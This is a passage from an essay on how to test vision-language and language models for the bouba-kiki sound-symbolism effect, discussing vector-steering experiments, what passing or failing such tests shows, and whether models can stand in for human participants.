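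The researchers then averaged the vectors of all images with a given word, or a given ink, and edited an image's vector by subtracting one average and adding another. They counted an edit as successful if the new vector was closer to the caption for the new word or colour than to the original caption. Word edits succeeded for every pair of words, but ink edits succeeded for only 36.67% of pairs. The averages for different inks were very similar, with a mean cosine of 0.79, so swapping them changed the vector little. Teker and colleagues acknowledge that this method may underestimate how far colour can be steered.

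The same edit would add little to a bouba-kiki test of CLIP. Moving an image vector from "curved" to "jagged" and comparing its similarity to "kitaki" and "bodubo" gives the same result, apart from rescaling, as the difference of similarities between words and drawings. A researcher can compute that difference without editing anything. CLIP's image vector is its final output, so there is no later computation in which to test whether the edit has an effect.

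In a chat model, many layers lie between the image vectors and the answer, so steering is more informative. The researcher could average the image vectors of many spiky drawings and of many round ones to get two directions, swap one direction for the other in the vectors of a new drawing, and ask the model to choose between two new names. As a control, the researcher could make an edit of the same size that changes the drawing's colour instead. If only the outline edit switches the name, the model's choice depends on the outline. The model could still be applying a remembered rule about k and t, because that rule would also depend on the outline.

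## What passing or failing supports

A model that chooses names based on a shape's outline may still have learned to do so from texts about sound symbolism. Whether this matters depends on the claim, because showing that a model has an association takes less evidence than showing that it has one for the same reason as people. Using a model in place of human participants raises further problems.

### From answers to an association

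A researcher who infers from a model's answers that it links spelling to outline relies on four premises:

- *Above chance.* The model gave more congruent answers than a responder without the link would give in the same design.
- *Relevant features.* The answers depended on the spelling and the outline, and not on the order of the options, a favourite word or some other difference between the pictures.
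- *No ready-made answer.* The model did not take its answers from descriptions of the experiment or from a hint in the prompt.
- *Generality.* Other words, drawings and wordings of the same kind would give the same result.

If any premise is false, the conclusion doesn't follow, even if the answers look human. GPT-4 scored 86% on Kiki/Bouba, far above chance, but this result did not extend to new names. The Claude models reported a Kanizsa triangle more often in the control images than in the illusion, so their answers did not depend on the feature that makes people see the triangle.

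How far a result should change a researcher's mind depends on how likely it was with and without an association:

odds after the test = odds before × P(result | association) / P(result | no association)

When a test is hard to pass by accident and easy to fail for unrelated reasons, a pass is stronger evidence for an association than a failure is against one. As an invented example, suppose a model with an association passes a balanced test with new words 60% of the time, because bias and noise can hide a weak link, and a model without one passes 5% of the time. Starting from even odds, a pass raises the probability of an association to 92%, while a failure lowers it only to 30%. A pass on the famous pair is much weaker evidence if a model with an association passes 95% of the time and a model without one passes 80% of the time through recall. That pass multiplies the odds of an association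 by only 1.2.

The table applies only if the researcher has balanced the order of the options. The rows on reversed images and internal evidence also require the model to succeed on new items under every prompt.

| Result | Strongest conclusion | Explanations still open |
|---|---|---|
| Congruent answers for famous items only | The model gives the published answer for these words or figures | Recall; other connotations of the famous words; an association too weak to show with new items |
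| Congruent answers for new items, but only under an informed prompt | The model can give human-like answers once the prompt names the effect | A weak association that the prompt brought out; a recalled rule; compliance |
| Congruent answers for new items under every prompt | The preference extends beyond the famous items and needs no hint | A recalled rule; a fixed preference for certain words, if all the pictures have the same kind of outline |
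| Answers also follow the reversed image | Something that differs between the two images determines the answer | A recalled rule; a feature that changed along with the outline |
| Internal evidence agrees: editing the outline inside the model changes the name, and an equal edit to the colour does not | The model uses its representation of the outline to choose the name | A recalled rule that works through this representation |
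| Chance-level answers to new items, although the model passes every check | Any association is too weak to show in this test | A weak association; an association that this question doesn't draw on |

A recalled rule is hard to exclude because it predicts the same answers as a direct link for every word it covers. But a model that applies the rule to new words without a hint has an association in the ordinary sense, since its answers follow the features of the stimulus. It learned the link from a description instead of from many ordinary words. Testing many pairs of letters could help show how the model learned the link. A textbook rule covers a few classes of sounds and predicts nothing for most single pairs, such as c and j, whereas a link learned from vocabulary should vary in strength from letter to letter.

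### When a failure counts

A researcher who concludes from a failure that a model lacks the association is assuming that a model with the association would have passed. *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (Firestone, 2020) explains why this assumption is often wrong, distinguishing competence, which is what a system knows, from performance, which is what it does when tested. Babies drop toys as if they knew nothing about gravity, but they stare longer at puppet shows in which an unsupported object floats, so poor motor control explains the dropped toys better than ignorance does.

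The same distinction can make a failure more convincing. Chimpanzees raised among English speakers don't learn to talk, but their vocal tract could be the reason. Researchers therefore taught American Sign Language to a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, who learned some signs but not the grammar. That failure is much better evidence that chimpanzees lack the capacity for language.

Firestone recommends three ways to make comparisons between people and machines fairer, each drawn from work on image classifiers:

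- *Give the machine human limits.* Changes too small for people to notice can make a network misclassify a picture. When researchers required the changes to work through a model of the human retina, the altered pictures also misled people who saw them briefly.
- *Give people the machine's limits.* Some networks label certain patterns of noise "crossword puzzle", which looks absurd. People who had to choose from the network's own labels agreed with it more often than chance.
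- *Fit the task to each.* People recognise an object from a small patch of a photograph until the patch falls below a critical size, whereas networks seemed to decline gradually. But the researchers had chosen the patches in experiments with people. With patches chosen for networks, the networks showed the same sudden drop.

In a bouba-kiki test, researchers could give people the model's limits by showing each rater only one picture, so that no one can infer from the whole set that the outline was varied. They could also fit the task to the model by changing how it receives the words, since Kouwenhoven and colleagues suspect that splitting words into tokens weakens possible links with shapes. *Bringing comparative cognition approaches to AI systems* (Voudouris, Cheke and Schulz, 2025) describes a similar problem in arithmetic, where language models did much better on large numbers when researchers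 made the tokenizer split the digits from right to left. A researcher could write "k-i-t-a-k-i", check that each letter gets its own token, and see whether the model's preference grows.

This advice seems to conflict with Ivanova (2023). *Toward Best Research Practices in AI Psychology* recommends testing people and models under the same conditions by default, though it allows differences that researchers justify and report. Identical conditions suit claims about how far a model's answers differ from people's, while adapted conditions suit claims about what the model can do at all. Researchers with the resources should test under both.

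The distinction between performance and competence also has a drawback, since anyone can use it to suppose a hidden ability behind any failure. Researchers can limit this by reporting which effect sizes the test excludes. With 200 independent answers, little bias and a score of 50%, the 95% interval runs from 43% to 57%. In the experiment by Ćwiek and colleagues, between 72% and 86% of people's single answers were congruent, so the result would exclude an effect of that size in this task but not a weak one.

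Firestone gives one example of a machine failure that probably reflects a real lack of ability. Nine image classifiers learned to judge whether one shape enclosed another, but all stayed at or near chance at judging whether two shapes were the same. People had the same two options and found the task trivial, so neither poor image resolution nor a restricted set of labels could explain the failure. The conclusion applies to that kind of network, and current VLMs would need to be tested separately.

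### Passing for an unexpected reason

Both passing and failing a test can be misleading. Frank (2023), in *Baby steps in evaluating the capacities of large language models*, recommends using methods from developmental psychology to find out which abstractions underlie a model's behaviour. Ivanova gives 14 practical recommendations for doing this, including using new items, adding control conditions for each alternative strategy and checking whether success extends beyond a single test.

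Ivanova warns that slightly changing a famous item doesn't make it new, because a model may still connect it with the original. Model-generated items need separate checks, since they may resemble the model's training data or follow patterns that make the task easier for it.

The Winograd Schema Challenge, a test of everyday knowledge from 2012, shows that a model can answer correctly without using the knowledge being tested. One question describes a trophy that won't go into a suitcase because "it's too small", and asks which of the two is too small. The answer is the suitcase, and replacing "small" with "large" changes the answer to the trophy. By 2020, language models were answering more than 90% of such questions correctly. But they also scored above chance when researchers cut the sentence down to "because it's too small", which gives no reason to prefer either object. Learned word associations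 had therefore produced some of the correct answers.

Ivanova concludes from this case that researchers can't assume a task requires the ability they had in mind. In a bouba-kiki test with generated pictures, for example, the spiky pictures might also be darker. A link between spelling and brightness would then produce congruent answers just as well as the link between spelling and outline that researchers may assume is necessary.

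Melanie Mitchell makes a similar case in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, an essay based on a 2025 keynote lecture. Mitchell's group gave people and models puzzles that required inferring a rule from pairs of coloured grids and applying it to a new grid. When people produced the right grid, they stated the intended rule about 90% of the time, compared with about 70% for the models. When the models received the grids as images, they sometimes stated the right rule but produced the wrong grid. Accuracy alone can therefore make a model look either more or less competent than it is.

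Asking a model for the rule behind its choice would be less useful in a bouba-kiki test, because the model could repeat a published explanation for choosing "kiki" even if it chose the name for another reason.

### Associations learned from text

Kouwenhoven and colleagues argue that learning about a cross-modal effect from data is different from having a mechanism that produces it. On their view, a model without a body learns statistical regularities and need not acquire the preferences of the people who wrote its training data. This distinction is reasonable, but their own results don't illustrate it well. They draw it from CLIP's failure with the classic words, but CLIP also showed no sign of knowing about the published effect. GPT-4 illustrates the distinction better because it did well only with the famous names.

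A model may still acquire a real association from text. Loakman and colleagues point out that English spelling reflects pronunciation fairly regularly, so a model can learn which letter sequences go with which meanings without hearing anything. The link between sound and meaning is inconsistent in English, though. "Tiny" and "mini" contain the vowel that people associate with small things, but "small" doesn't.

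The best evidence for this view comes from Zhao, who had three language models rate nonwords on nine scales. English readers judged two separately drawn word pairs for each of the 220 letter contrasts. The share of readers who preferred a given letter correlated at 0.83 between the two pairs, so their choices depended mainly on the letter rather than the rest of the word. Readers also agreed with the models more often where the models' ratings differed more. A few memorised rules probably could not produce this pattern across so many contrasts.

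Zhao then played nonwords to speakers of English, Spanish, Japanese, Mandarin and Arabic, who never saw the spelling. Across 70 contrasts, their choices correlated at 0.885 with those of models that had only read the words. The models therefore partly predicted the listeners' choices, but the correlation is probably higher than it would be for letters in general, because Zhao had selected 30 of the contrasts for strong agreement among the models, and 20 others used questions on which readers had already largely agreed.

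The models' ratings also varied with how people pronounce the letters. Consonants such as m, n and l, which let air flow without friction, received rounder ratings than others. The correlation was −0.64 (negative because higher ratings meant spikier), the same as in the readers' choices. The models had therefore learned some information about speech from text.

These results count against the idea that a model trained on text can only repeat what people have written about sound symbolism. They don't show that the same models would match new words to drawings, since Zhao used no pictures and the questions named the dimension, such as size or shape. The link may exist only among words, as Kouwenhoven and colleagues suspect is the case with CLIP.

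### The human reason

A model can have an association without having acquired it the way people do. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) warns against dismissing a model's real competence only because it differs from the human one. *The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes another bias, "anthropofabulation", in which researchers score nonhuman performance against an exaggerated idea of what people can do. A clear example would be comparing a model with the popular 95% figure for bouba-kiki instead of the 72% that Ćwiek and colleagues measured.

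The claim that a model gives congruent answers for the same reason people do is harder to assess because researchers disagree about what that reason is. Zhao cites a finding that deaf and hard-of-hearing people are sensitive to sound symbolism but lose this sensitivity when their lips and tongue are restrained. This suggests that articulation matters, but chicks show the effect without being able to pronounce either word. Several mechanisms may contribute in people, and a deaf person can have the association even though hearing did not produce it.

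A VLM that receives only text and images can't share a human mechanism that requires a mouth or ears. At most, it could share one that depends on regularities in language. People probably helped create those regularities by preferring certain sounds for certain meanings, so the model would have learned indirectly from the human effect.

Researchers could test whether the origin of the association matters in practice by using a language that departs from the general pattern. Japanese models, for example, scored p as round, perhaps because of Japanese words for chubby or puffy things, although English-based schemes class it as sharp. If Japanese speakers match new words with p to spiky shapes and a Japanese model matches them to round ones, the model has learned an association from the vocabulary, and people's perception overrides it. If both choose round shapes, language may shape the human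 preference too. The published result for Japanese speakers can't settle this, because neither "bouba" nor "kiki" contains a p.

Similar answers are not enough to show a similar mechanism. Ivanova suggests also comparing errors, performance on new tasks and internal representations. In a bouba-kiki test, a researcher could use words that sound alike but are spelled differently, such as "kiki" and "keekee". Listeners can't tell them apart, so if a model's preference depends strongly on the spelling, it has not learned the pattern that listeners follow. People who read the words should take the same test, because Zhao found that readers distinguish c, k, q and x even though the analysis treated all four as the same k sound.

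Yovel (2025) is more optimistic about AI in psychology, arguing that its human-like representations allow it to serve as a computational model of perception and cognition. For this use, a model must share the part of the human mechanism that the researcher wants to explain, though it can differ from people in other ways. Frank and Goodman propose using models trained on about as much data as a person receives and testing them with careful experiments. CLIP was trained on 400 million image-text pairs, far more than any child sees. A researcher who trained a model for the purpose could remove sound-symbolic words from the training captions and test whether the association disappears. The result would show whether such words are necessary for the association in that model, and would make vocabulary a more or less plausible source of the association in people.

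### Standing in for participants

A model can stand in for participants if it accurately predicts their answers, even if it produces them by a different mechanism. This condition is still hard to meet, because researchers need participants most when they don't yet know the answer. Loakman and colleagues reject replacing people entirely and see experiments on models mainly as a prototyping tool, for example for trying out product names before a focus group.

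Zhao's results support this limited use. For 54 word pairs on which the models had strong and consistent preferences, English readers chose the predicted word in 85.3% of trials, compared with 65.7% across all contrasts, so the models helped find items that work well with people. But the models' combined ratings did not match readers' choices on about one in five of the 440 items in the full test, and a researcher without human data would not have known which ones.

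The choice of model also matters. The three commercial models agreed with readers on 72–79% of the items, while the open models Llama 3.3 70B and OLMo 2 13B agreed on 65.8% and 56.1%. OLMo's ratings hardly replicated when Zhao repeated the questions. Zhao therefore calls the models a screening instrument and bases the paper's claims on the human experiments.

Good predictions of the average would still leave out differences between people. Ćwiek and colleagues, for example, found that Swedish speakers showed the effect far more often than Romanian speakers. Repeatedly prompting a model in English can't reveal such a difference, and prompting it in Romanian would help only if the model had learned how Romanian speakers respond. Ivanova notes that people from rich, educated, Western societies contribute a disproportionate share of training data, so model answers may reflect them more than others.

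Replacing human participants with models is especially risky when a model recalls the experiment, because it then repeats the published results, including mistaken ones. Mitchell describes a 2007 study in which babies watched one puppet help another up a hill and a third push it down. Almost all the babies later reached for the helper. In 2024, a much larger replication across 37 laboratories found no significant preference. A model asked in 2023 to predict what babies would do might well have given the published answer, and researchers would have concluded that it had simulated babies successfully.

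### From one test to an ability

Researchers often want to claim more than that a model links certain spellings to certain outlines. They may say that a test measures cross-modal understanding or human-like vision. These abilities are constructs, which means that nobody can observe them directly. A test has construct validity if it accurately measures its intended construct. Mitchell adds that scores on a valid test should predict performance in other situations that require the ability.

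A test's construct validity for people does not automatically carry over to models. People who score well on one mental test tend to score well on others, which psychologists use as evidence for a few underlying abilities. According to *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026), researchers should keep the benefits of measurement theory but can't expect the statistical models built on this pattern to apply to language models in the same way. In VI-Probe, Qwen3-VL-235B was nearly perfect on altered Müller-Lyer images and always wrong on altered Ebbinghaus images, so a researcher who had only one of these results would have badly misjudged how the model handles illusions of size.

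Bouba-kiki has an additional problem, because it measures something different when the participant reads the words as tokens. Even a perfect score would not show that a VLM connects two senses as people do. Testing audio models comes closer to measuring what the original experiment did, but researchers still need to check that the models recognised the words.

Negative results are just as easy to overgeneralize. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested two versions of CLIP and concluded that current VLMs lack a key component of human-like multisensory understanding. They acknowledge that they tested only CLIP, and that when a VLM connects CLIP's image encoder to a language model, the connecting layer might learn a preference that CLIP lacks. Their results support a conclusion only about CLIP and the words and drawings they used.

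To support a general claim about cross-modal understanding, a researcher would need several tests that differ in content and format. The tests could cover shape and size, use written and spoken words, and have the model name a drawing in some cases and choose a drawing for a name in others. Models that do well on one test should tend to do well on the others, and their scores should not simply follow how well they answer unrelated multiple-choice questions. If the scores do follow this, the shared factor may be skill at answering such questions. Ivanova makes the same point about logical reasoning: success on 20 tasks that differ in content and format is much better evidence of the ability than success on one.
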